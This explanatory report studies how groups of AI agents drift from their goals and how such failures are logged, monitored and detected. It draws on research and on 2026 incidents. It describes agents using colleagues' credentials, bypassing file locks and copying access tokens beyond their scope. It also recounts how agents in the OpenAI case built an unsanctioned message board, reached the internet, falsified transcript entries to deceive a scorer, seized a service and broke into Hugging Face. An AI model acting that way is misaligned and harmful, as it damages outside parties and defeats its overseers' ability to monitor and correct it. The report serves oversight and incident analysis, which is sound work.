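*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) measured how often coding agents exceed their scope. Lim and Neo took 100 real programming sessions, had an AI model continue each one towards a chosen temptation to overstep, and tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Average overreach was low, between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, but it depended heavily on the situation. Agents used a colleague's credentials in 1% to 6% of cases, while rates across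 all scenarios ranged from 1% to 94%. An explicit ban stopped two of the models from bypassing a file lock, but Kimi K3 still did so.

Tests can understate how often agents take unauthorised actions if they spell out what the agent may do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that statement from otherwise matching tasks, and the rate of unauthorised actions on Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. *SNARE* (2026) adds that an agent can exceed its scope at any step and still pass the check on the finished task. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's account of its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copying access tokens to a remote computer to restart a stalled job. The user had only asked it to keep the job alive.

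### From simulations to deployed agents

The simulations show that drift can happen and let researchers test possible causes one at a time, but they do not show how often deployed agents drift. In the trading task, the agent has two incompatible goals, and messages push it towards the wrong one for years of simulated time. A real purchasing agent has to balance price, safety and delivery, and may go weeks without anyone arguing for a different aim. Real work could also be harder, because the right choice is often less obvious and the job may last much longer than the roughly 100,000 tokens of the early tests.

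Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Menon and colleagues saw signs of this in some transcripts. Lim and Neo's method reduces the problem by starting from real work. When an AI judge compared their continued sessions with other real sessions, it picked the continued session as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the original sessions at almost the same rate, but wholly invented scenarios only 29% of the time. No agent clearly stated that it was being tested in any of the 900 tests, though an agent could recognise a test without saying so.

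Researchers design their experiments so that they know the correct choice at every step and have a neutral run for comparison, but a company usually sees only what its agents did. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that drift is hard to detect because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. The purchasing company could create a rough baseline by giving some of a long-running agent's decisions to a fresh agent that has the original instruction and the same supplier data but none of the history. If the old agent accepts a supplier that the fresh one rejects, someone should investigate. This comparison would miss any fault that the two agents share, such as a badly stated goal.

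## How can a group's goal change without anyone noticing?

A group of agents can end up pursuing the wrong goal even if each agent follows the instruction it received. The instruction may have changed as it passed through the group, or all the agents may rely on the same false fact. This can happen in four main ways: handoffs lose part of the goal, similar models make the same mistake and appear to confirm one another, the group's shared facts or terms change, or the reasoning is scattered over so many records that nobody puts it together. None of these requires an agent to deceive anyone.

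### Handoffs that lose part of the goal

The purchasing company's orchestrator starts with management's goal and instructs an agent that searches for suppliers. That agent instructs a second, which compares offers, and the second instructs a third, which places orders. Each agent rewrites the instruction for the next.

| Who writes the instruction | Wording | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Cheapest supplier that meets our safety standard | |
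| Orchestrator | Cheapest supplier certified to our safety standard | A certificate now stands in for safety |
| Search agent | Cheapest supplier with a safety certificate | The certificate may be for another standard |
| Comparison agent | Cheapest supplier with a certificate on file | The certificate may have expired, or may have nothing to do with safety |

Each version of the instruction is a fair paraphrase of the one before. A reviewer who opens the final order sees a low price, a certificate on file and an agent that followed its instruction exactly. She can find the fault only by comparing that instruction with management's original.

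A simple calculation shows how small losses add up. If each handoff preserves a share r of the meaning, the share left after n handoffs is

M = rⁿ.

If each handoff keeps 98% of the meaning (r = 0.98), then after 20 handoffs (n = 20) M is about 0.67, so about a third of the meaning is lost. Suppose the company sets an alarm for any loss above 5%. If the alarm compares each version with the previous one, the loss is 2% every time and the alarm never goes off. Comparing each version with the original instead gives losses of 2%, 4% and 5.9%, so the alarm goes off at the third handoff.

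Treating meaning as a percentage is a simplification. The instruction "cheapest supplier with a certificate on file" keeps most of the original goal but loses the part that protects people. Handoffs are also unlikely to lose equal amounts. One may drop a rule entirely while the next nineteen change nothing, and an agent that can read the original may restore what an earlier one left out. The case for comparing with the original doesn't depend on the exact numbers, but somebody has to keep the original up to date. Otherwise, the alarm will also go off when management changes the goal.

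In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), agents that delegated part of a task frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened its limits, such as price ceilings and approval requirements, and unauthorised actions followed. The study covered more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiation, with models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own documents and credentials and acted for a different person or organisation. The scenarios were meant to diagnose failures, not to measure how common they are in practice. The purchasing agents, by contrast, work for one company and share a file, so they could check the original goal more easily.

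Repeated summaries can also make a claim stronger than the evidence for it. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, describes an example from the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents with their own computers pursue shared goals and talk in a group chat. The agents had built an online benefits checker and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this as "social proof" that the tool was useful and saved it for future outreach. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Kozobarich explains that when an agent condenses its memory, it tends to keep the conclusion and drop the doubts about it.

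### False agreement among similar models

The purchasing company could have three agents check every certificate and accept the majority's answer. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. If all three run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the two extra agents add nothing.

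Most cases probably lie somewhere in between. For two agents with the same error rate e, and a correlation ρ between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

P = e² + ρe(1 − e).

If two agents each have a 10% chance of making a mistake and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both make it is 5.5%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. If one agent has made the mistake, there is a 55% chance that the other has too.

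Suppose a certifier writes a certificate's expiry date as "04/11/2026", meaning 11 April. All three agents read it as 4 November and approve the certificate through the summer. They have treated an ambiguous date as certain, and the reviewer sees three approvals and no dissent. She may trust these more than a single approval, though they are hardly better evidence. Agents built on different models might not all misread the date, but they could still make the same mistake if they all rely on the same false note or if each sees the previous agent's answer before giving its own.

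*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports two examples from groups of agents estimating probabilities. In one group, the agents criticised one another's estimates, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, later agents in a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking that earlier ones had found substantial evidence. These two cases don't show how often false agreement occurs.

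Agreement can even outweigh a correct record. In a game that Kozobarich observed, some agents were secret saboteurs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the group chat that it was one of them, then denied saying so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but some others couldn't find the message. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

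The agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study rarely checked each other's work in ways that would expose a shared mistake. They sometimes repeated a peer's calculation, but no agent in any run went back to a document or other source to test a peer's factual claim. One lead agent relied on website text that a peer had quoted and wrote "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" in its report. A reviewer would see four sources, but the lead agent had seen them only through its peer's quotations.

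### Drift in shared facts and terms

Shared-understanding drift is a change in the facts, terms or conventions that a group relies on, away from the truth or the assigned task. It can begin with an ambiguous word. In the supplier file, "approved" might at first mean that an employee has checked the supplier's certificate. Then an agent marks a supplier "approved" after its certificate arrives but before anyone has read it. Other agents copy this use, and after a month "approved" means only that a document exists. The reviewer sees that every supplier is approved, and the word looks the same in the old entries and the new ones.

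In the AI Village, the drift began with an invented fact. In May and June 2025, four agents were trying to write an interactive story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, an account by the project's organisers, OpenAI's model o3 made up a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", so the group now had a file whose name suggested that the list existed.

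All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts. Several people told them repeatedly that there had never been a list, but the agents kept searching. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. The agents eventually gave up, and 23 people came to the event.

The project's timeline, AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, adds that o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that did not exist. An AI model wrote that summary, which comes with a warning that it may contain errors. The page also quotes an organiser's message about a related false memory, that the agents had lost replies to their sign-up form. He told the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated the loss and then all of them had recorded it. Each agent's memory would then have seemed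 to confirm the others'.

These models are now old, and the Village is not a controlled experiment, since visitors could write to the agents and distract them. The case is still informative about oversight because the human correction was clear and repeated, yet the agents treated it as one more message to weigh against their own records. Kozobarich describes a similar incident in which agents interpreted such a correction as gaslighting. They took logs showing that they had searched for a document as evidence that the document existed. If the purchasing agents behaved the same way, telling them that a certificate was invalid might not be enough. The supervisor would also have to correct the supplier file and every agent's memory.

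A group can also settle on a convention that nobody chose. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; later published in *Science Advances*) tested this with groups of 24 agents. Each group's agents all ran on the same model. At each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if their choices matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. With all four models tested, the whole group ended up using one letter, though the least advanced model took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

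Some letters won more often than chance would explain, even when individual agents had no preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from half. By an agent's third meeting, the figure was 56.3%. Agents nearly always repeated a letter that had worked and switched after a failure, so this small lean towards M reinforced itself. A company that tested each agent separately before connecting them would have found no bias.

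After a group had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the alternative. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest of the group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% figure came from groups of 48, where it is one agent. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any such agents.

This experiment is good evidence that a bias can arise between agents, but it doesn't show that a group would abandon a safety rule in the same way. The agents' only reason to prefer a letter was that it matched another agent's choice, while a purchasing agent has a safety standard to meet, which should give it a reason to resist a bad convention. The experiment also used models from 2023 and 2024.

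### Reasoning scattered over many records

The facts that reveal a problem may be spread across several agents' traces. For example, one purchasing agent records that a glove maker has moved production to a new factory. Another records that the gloves' certificate covers only the old factory. A third finds the certificate on file and places an order. Together, these records show that nobody has certified the gloves from the new factory, but no agent has drawn that conclusion, so it isn't in any trace. A reviewer who reads any one trace sees ordinary work, and a monitor that searches each agent's chain of thought for a bad plan finds nothing because no agent had one.

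*ToMAS* (2026) tests how well agents keep track of what other agents know. It reports that agents often fail to combine information spread among them, even when they exchange messages successfully. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' legal scenarios, an agent listed an expert's report as "not provided" because it had never contacted the agent that had it. A reviewer reading the finished document would have thought the report was missing. Final records also often lost the link between an action and the instruction that authorised it.

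Keeping all the records does not guarantee that anyone can use them. In *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate, Collins and colleagues distinguish between available information and information that an observer can understand. One concern Reid and colleagues raise is that messages between agents may drift beyond what people can read. The supervisor might then not understand the records even if she had time to study them all.

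### When no single step is at fault

Harm can also come from a combination of steps that were each reasonable, which is sometimes called diffuse causation. Suppose the purchasing system has three sensible rules. Agents prefer highly rated suppliers, each completed order raises a supplier's rating, and highly rated suppliers get fewer certificate checks. Together, these rules form a loop in which a cheap supplier's orders raise its rating, which brings it more orders and fewer checks. When its certificate expires, nobody notices, although every agent and rule has worked as intended.

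*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that interactions among controllers can cause accidents in this way even when every component works as designed. In a harmless example from Kozobarich, the Village agents set out to plan a scavenger hunt for people and within five minutes had expanded it into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Each addition looked sensible, because a hunt needs locations, locations need data, and data may need a dashboard. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the agents, described the tendency as drift "toward locally-sensible actions that are globally thesis-inconsistent".

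An earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), also attributes much of the failure in multi-agent systems to how people organise the agents. The researchers collected 1,642 traces from seven systems that did programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts first studied about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and each expert spent over 20 hours on the work. The researchers derived 14 types of failure from these traces, and an AI model then labelled the full collection.

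| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, missing a task requirement, not recognising that the task is complete |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting differently from the stated reasoning, straying from the task, making a wrong assumption instead of asking |
| Verification | 24% | Checking incorrectly, checking too little, stopping too early |

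The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. They used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current systems may do much better. Most of the failures were ordinary breakdowns rather than gradual changes of goal. Straying from the task accounted for 7.4% of them and lost context for 2.8%.

The study is also a reason not to call every group failure diffuse, because an investigator can often find the step where things went wrong. In one trace, an agent that managed a phone app didn't tell its supervisor agent what format the username had to take. The supervisor didn't ask, and repeated logins failed. The contact list can also be traced to its start, when o3 invented it and Sonnet created the file. A company that hasn't looked for such a step could use "the system did it" as an excuse. But if the company looks and finds none, correcting one agent won't help. In the supplier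 loop, somebody has to change how the rules work together, for example by requiring the same certificate check regardless of a supplier's rating.

### How much did people direct the agents on Moltbook?

When a person intervenes in a group of agents, the group can appear to have changed its own aims. This may have happened on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In its first days, agents there seemed to found a religion called Crustafarianism, publish manifestos against humanity and begin inventing a private language.

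*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by some 185,000 active agents on a forum up to early October. The forum resembled those used by people in several respects. For example, a few posts attracted most of the discussion, and interest in a post faded quickly. These patterns don't show who decided what the agents posted. De Marzo and colleagues also cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the forum's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

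In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to identify human influence from the timing of posts. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore measured how irregularly each account posted, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the times between posts divided by their average). Li classified accounts with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in a two-week period, 15.3% appeared autonomous, 54.8% appeared human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them, and none clearly began with an autonomous agent. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments.

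A 44-hour shutdown helped test the method, because the operators had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports Li's interpretation, but timing is an imperfect sign of human influence. An agent will also look irregular if it wakes on schedule but sometimes decides not to post, or if it loses its connection. The result also depends on how the calculation treats long gaps, since 19 intervals of four hours and one of 44 give a coefficient of about 1.5. Li also found no significant link between an account's timing and signs of human direction in its posts, such as promotional language.

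Regular timing doesn't prove independence either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that operators write files that set an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules, so an agent may follow a person's instructions on a regular schedule. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that changes to firm rules in the agents' instructions altered their behaviour overnight, although the agents largely ignored softer guidance. Their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary did not change, which suggests these came from the models.

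People therefore appear to have directed much of the activity that drew attention to Moltbook, but the available methods can't reliably measure how much. This makes Moltbook weak evidence that agents organise themselves. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is stronger evidence, since all the agents involved belonged to OpenAI. If the purchasing agents suddenly change suppliers, their supervisor should find out whether somebody has edited their instructions before concluding that they drifted on their own.

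### Can a group correct its own errors?

More agents can also mean more chances to catch a mistake. Cemri and colleagues found that systems with agents assigned to check the work generally had fewer failures, though many of these agents did only superficial checks. In ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, a chess program passed review because the code compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. When the researchers added a step that compared the product with the original objective, ChatDev's success on a set of programming tasks rose by 15.6% with the same underlying model.

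The Village agents also sometimes corrected themselves. Kozobarich reports that within a session they often noticed when something didn't match what they thought they had done, and went back to their action logs. According to AI Digest, two days before the 2025 event the agents believed nobody had signed up, until Claude Opus 4 opened the sign-up form and found eight replies.

In these examples, an agent consulted something other than its peers' conclusions, such as the original task, a log or the form itself. Discussion alone gives less reason for confidence. *ToMAS* cites research in which simpler systems generally did better than groups of agents on the same budget. One of these simpler systems has a single model produce several answers and keeps the best.

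The purchasing company could improve its chances by giving one agent management's original goal and access to the certifier's register, but not the other agents' opinions. It would also have to ensure that the agent's findings have an effect, because Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often noticed a contradiction and did nothing about it. If the checking agent can only add a comment to the supplier file, the orders may go out anyway, so the company's software should hold them until somebody resolves the discrepancy.

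## How long have real failures gone unnoticed?

In May 2026, AI agents at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another during training, although the company meant most of them to work in isolation. Ten weeks later, OpenAI discovered that a group of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble several times during those ten weeks.

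To explain a delay like this, it helps to know when the failure started, when somebody received the first signal, when people recognised what it meant, and when they contained the failure. A long gap before the first signal suggests nobody was looking or the data was missing, while a long gap after it suggests people misread the signal or did not pass it on.

### Ten weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first message to 12 May. An agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note for other agents in an internal service that they all used. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet from runs that did not allow it. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access.

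On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the shared service. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and to the message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents continued for another week, until late on 4 July, when their traffic overloaded the service and it failed.

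The outage led to a proper investigation. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken over the service, so they took it offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had blocked the weakness they knew about and brought a rebuilt version online. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

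The intrusion into Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data.

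On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on the company's systems, and responders began stopping the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same event.

| Episode | Start | First signal at OpenAI | Recognition | Containment |
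|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages to one another | 12 May | About 26 May | 20 July | 20 July, after an accidental interruption on 6 July |
| Takeover of the shared internal service | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | 5 and 6 July, but incomplete |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face's announcement | 20 July | 13 July by Hugging Face, 20 July by OpenAI |

The exact dates involve some judgment. OpenAI says containment began on 20 July, but its own list of events shows that responders were stopping runs on the evening of the 19th. After 20 July, OpenAI was still working out what had gone wrong. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later concluded that the cause was models using unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks.

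### What caused each delay?

Containment came 69 days after the first note. A team had noticed the message board 55 days before containment, so the agents' speed explains little of the delay.

No one noticed for the first 14 days, mainly because people's attention was elsewhere. The notes were on OpenAI's own systems, but the company says it had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on employees' use of coding agents, not on research runs like these.

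In the 39 days between the team's observation and the outage, OpenAI failed to escalate the problem. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet, though more exactly, one team knew. OpenAI's explanation is that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A message board that agents built for themselves might concern the security, alignment or training staff, and each group could reasonably assume that it was another's job.

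Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring of the newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees are unnamed, and they warned about monitoring in general, not the message board.

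Responders misinterpreted the alert of 27 June. They had the data and correctly identified its source, but eight more days passed before anyone took the service offline. The test itself may have misled them, since people expect suspicious activity when agents are practising hacking. A purchasing supervisor could similarly dismiss an alert about an agent that has contacted hundreds of suppliers, because contacting suppliers is its job.

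This decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule of stopping runs after such alerts would have been sensible or would have halted research every week. But the staff could have told the people responsible for containment about the message board without stopping the run. That would have taken little effort, and it would have given the investigators of 5 July a reason to look at the agents' behaviour as well as the weakness in the software.

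Missing data was a larger factor in the intrusion going unrecognized for nine days. OpenAI could not see inside Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face had found an OpenAI address in its investigation. Each company's records were easier to understand alongside the other's, but the companies did not connect their evidence until 20 July, three days after they had been in contact.

Speed mattered most once an intrusion was under way. People had 46 days to act on the first observation before the agents entered Hugging Face, but only hours to limit the damage afterwards. There, the agents went from running code on one server to high-level control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert, but less than three hours after the alert the agents had already read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets on OpenAI's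 own systems.

The delay may also have made the agents more dangerous. The model behind most of the attack was in training while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI found that its agents shared data without authorisation more and more often during one of the training runs, and that training sometimes rewarded them for using methods nobody intended. If OpenAI had acted in May, it might have removed the message board and stopped the agents from learning from it.

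### Would the usual safeguards have helped?

OpenAI said in its first public statement that it had deliberately run the test without the classifiers that normally prevent its models from doing high-risk hacking, to measure the most the models could do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before they go ahead.

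The company says these production safeguards would have flagged the activity. Its claim about the classifiers is not very informative, because a filter against hacking would presumably also flag much of the permitted work in a hacking test. The claim about auto-review is more useful. In preliminary experiments on some of the runs, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. In a new test, models given the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's coding product attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often as before.

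OpenAI produced these results itself, after it knew what to look for. A flag helps only if software blocks the action or a person responds. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but its staff had already received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test continue.

If the results hold up, the incident provides little evidence about how often the same models would attack anyone while working for customers. It is more relevant to companies that remove safeguards for internal tests. Those companies then depend on the test being isolated and on people watching it, and both protections failed in this incident.

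### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

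The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each had only one million tokens, a person reading five tokens a second would need about 72,000 hours, or 36 working years, to read them all. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 in computing credits.

Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was again too much to check thoroughly. They made errors the researchers didn't catch for some time, and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. They also ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice these agents lying, but are not confident they would have caught it. They also say they could not have done the study in the time available without AI help.

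They also could not run the internal research model, and the agreed questions excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They had planned to spend only two days at OpenAI, with about 285 transcripts, and revised their account considerably when OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

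The records were not fully reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found small entries agents had falsified, apparently as experiments in deceiving an automated scorer. They found no larger falsifications but cannot rule them out. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries unless OpenAI is referring to different records.

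### How the agents came to share an aim

The investigation gives a real example of a group's aim changing. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. Tasks from this set made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had used a shortcut to get the answer, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI used no such scorer. Because of this false belief, hundreds of agents with separate tasks began to work together on ways to deceive the scorer.

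One agent, which nobody had put in charge, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this joint work, and that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's first statement had said instead that the agents were after the test's solutions. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in.

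The change was visible in the agents' reasoning. One wrote that they had diverged from the original task ("we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary"), and others recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their instructions. A person who read those lines on 11 July would probably have understood that something was wrong. The agents did not conceal their aim from people, and supervisors missed the change because nobody was reading the reasoning.

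Supervisors did not end the attack either. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### Shorter cases

The delays varied widely in other incidents from 2026. Sabin notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. According to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, and the tests dated back to April. The public therefore learned of the earliest test three to four months later, though Anthropic may have known sooner.

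In June, an agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The people responsible learned of it in August, between one and three months later. Acting promptly then could end any remaining access, but it could not undo what had happened in the meantime.

At Meta, an agent exposed data for two hours. This was short compared with the other cases, but the purchasing agents would take 2,400 consequential actions in that time. Closing off the data also does not retrieve any copies people made while it was exposed.

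In 122 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, a human maintainer did stop the harm by refusing a harmful contribution. Maintainers decide which changes a software project accepts, so the contribution could not take effect without the maintainer's approval. OpenAI's staff had a harder task because they had to notice the agents' activity and then interrupt it. One refusal doesn't show how reliably maintainers catch harmful contributions, especially when they have many to review.

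### The failures that nobody reports

These cases are a biased sample, because people know about them only through a service breaking down, a victim making an announcement, or a company going back through its records. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that by 25 September a wider review had led OpenAI to notify dozens of organisations about potentially harmful or unexpected activity by its models. OpenAI might not have looked for this activity without the Hugging Face incident.

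Published cases can make the average delay in finding failures look longer or shorter than it really is. A failure that nobody has found has no detection date, so the longest delays are missing from any comparison. Failures that a monitor blocks within seconds are rarely reported, so many of the shortest delays are missing too. Suppose ten failures begin on the same day. Software catches six at once and nobody publishes them, two are discovered and published after a month, and two remain hidden. The published record then shows an average delay of one month, which is accurate for only two of the ten.

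The known cases also come mainly from large AI developers, which have security teams, detailed logs and outside researchers interested in their mistakes. An ordinary company may have none of these. If its purchasing agent bought uncertified gloves, no server would be overloaded and the supplier would have no reason to complain. The company could learn more from a drill with planted false notes, because it would know when the notes were planted and could count the ones nobody finds.

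## What can logs and automated monitors catch?

Suppose an inspector finds that some of the purchasing company's gloves have no valid safety certificate. The company then needs to know which agent bought them, why, and how many other orders have the same fault. It can learn this from its records only if somebody designed them for that purpose.

### A usable record

Reid and colleagues recommend logging the full chain of events, including each agent's actions, handoffs and intermediate results. For the purchasing company, that means logging six kinds of information.

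| What the record holds | What the investigator uses it for |
|---|---|
| An identity for each running agent | Telling apart 40 agents that may all run on the same model |
| The person each agent acts for | Finding someone who can explain the task and answer for it |
| Messages between agents | Seeing how an instruction changed at each handoff |
| Tool calls and their results | Seeing what an agent looked up before it acted |
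| Changes to shared files, with their author and evidence | Following a false fact back to its source |
| The original goal, with its date | Comparing it with the instruction the agent received |

The identities can't be used to tell agents apart if the agents share passwords. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had many of its research workloads use the same credential for the internal service where agents left notes for one another. Reviewers could not have distinguished those agents using a log that recorded only the credential. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads after the outage in July. Reviewers may also be unable to trace an agent's actions to a person, for example when the agent serves several employees and nobody records whose request it was working on.

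Logging the evidence for each change to a shared file would have helped in the AI Village, where four agents spent days looking for an invented mailing list. Reid and colleagues point out that a note of who created the file, and on what basis, would have distinguished Claude Sonnet's empty file from a real list it had found. Agents should not be able to write to the log, since investigators found small falsified entries in OpenAI's transcripts.

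### Tracing one bad purchase

With such a record, an investigator can start from the gloves and work backwards:

1. The order went out at 10:00 on Tuesday. The log attributes it to agent 17, which was working for the head of purchasing.
2. Agent 17's tool calls show that it read the supplier's entry at 09:58 and found the status "approved". It never opened the certificate.
3. The file's history shows that agent 4 changed the status from "expired" to "approved" at 09:12. The only evidence attached is an email in which the supplier promises to renew the certificate.
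4. Agent 17's instruction was to find the "cheapest supplier with a certificate on file". Management's goal was the cheapest supplier that meets the safety standard. The messages show that the standard dropped out at a handoff at 06:00.

There are therefore two faults, and correcting the file would fix only the first. The investigator works forwards from 09:12 to list every agent that read the false entry and every order that followed. If there are 31 such orders, the company can put them on hold. If the log shows only who changed the file and not who read it, and the inspector came a week later, any of about 200,000 consequential actions could have resulted from the fault.

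Even a complete record may not help an investigator who cannot pick out the decisive step. Reid and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers can do this by giving them a sample of finished jobs and asking them to work out what happened, what evidence the agents used and where somebody could have intervened. The company can then measure how accurate the reviewers are, how long they take and which handoffs they miss.

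### What records cost

Storing a log of everything would be a minor expense for the purchasing company, although Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging everything would be impractical for a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. The purchasing company's agents take 288,000 consequential actions in ten days of continuous work. If each action leaves 50 kilobytes of text, the total is 14.4 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Reading the logs would cost more, because a monitoring model would have to process 3.6 billion tokens, at about four characters to a token.

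Recording only a sample of actions saves money. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of computer networks, where engineers may log one packet of data in a thousand. That works for measuring traffic but not for finding rare events. If 29 of the 288,000 actions are harmful, a sample of one in a thousand has about a 3% chance of including any of them. Srikumar and Nguyen also suggest watching high-stakes work more closely, which suits the company better. The company could keep full records of payments and of every action involving the supplier file, and brief records of catalogue searches.

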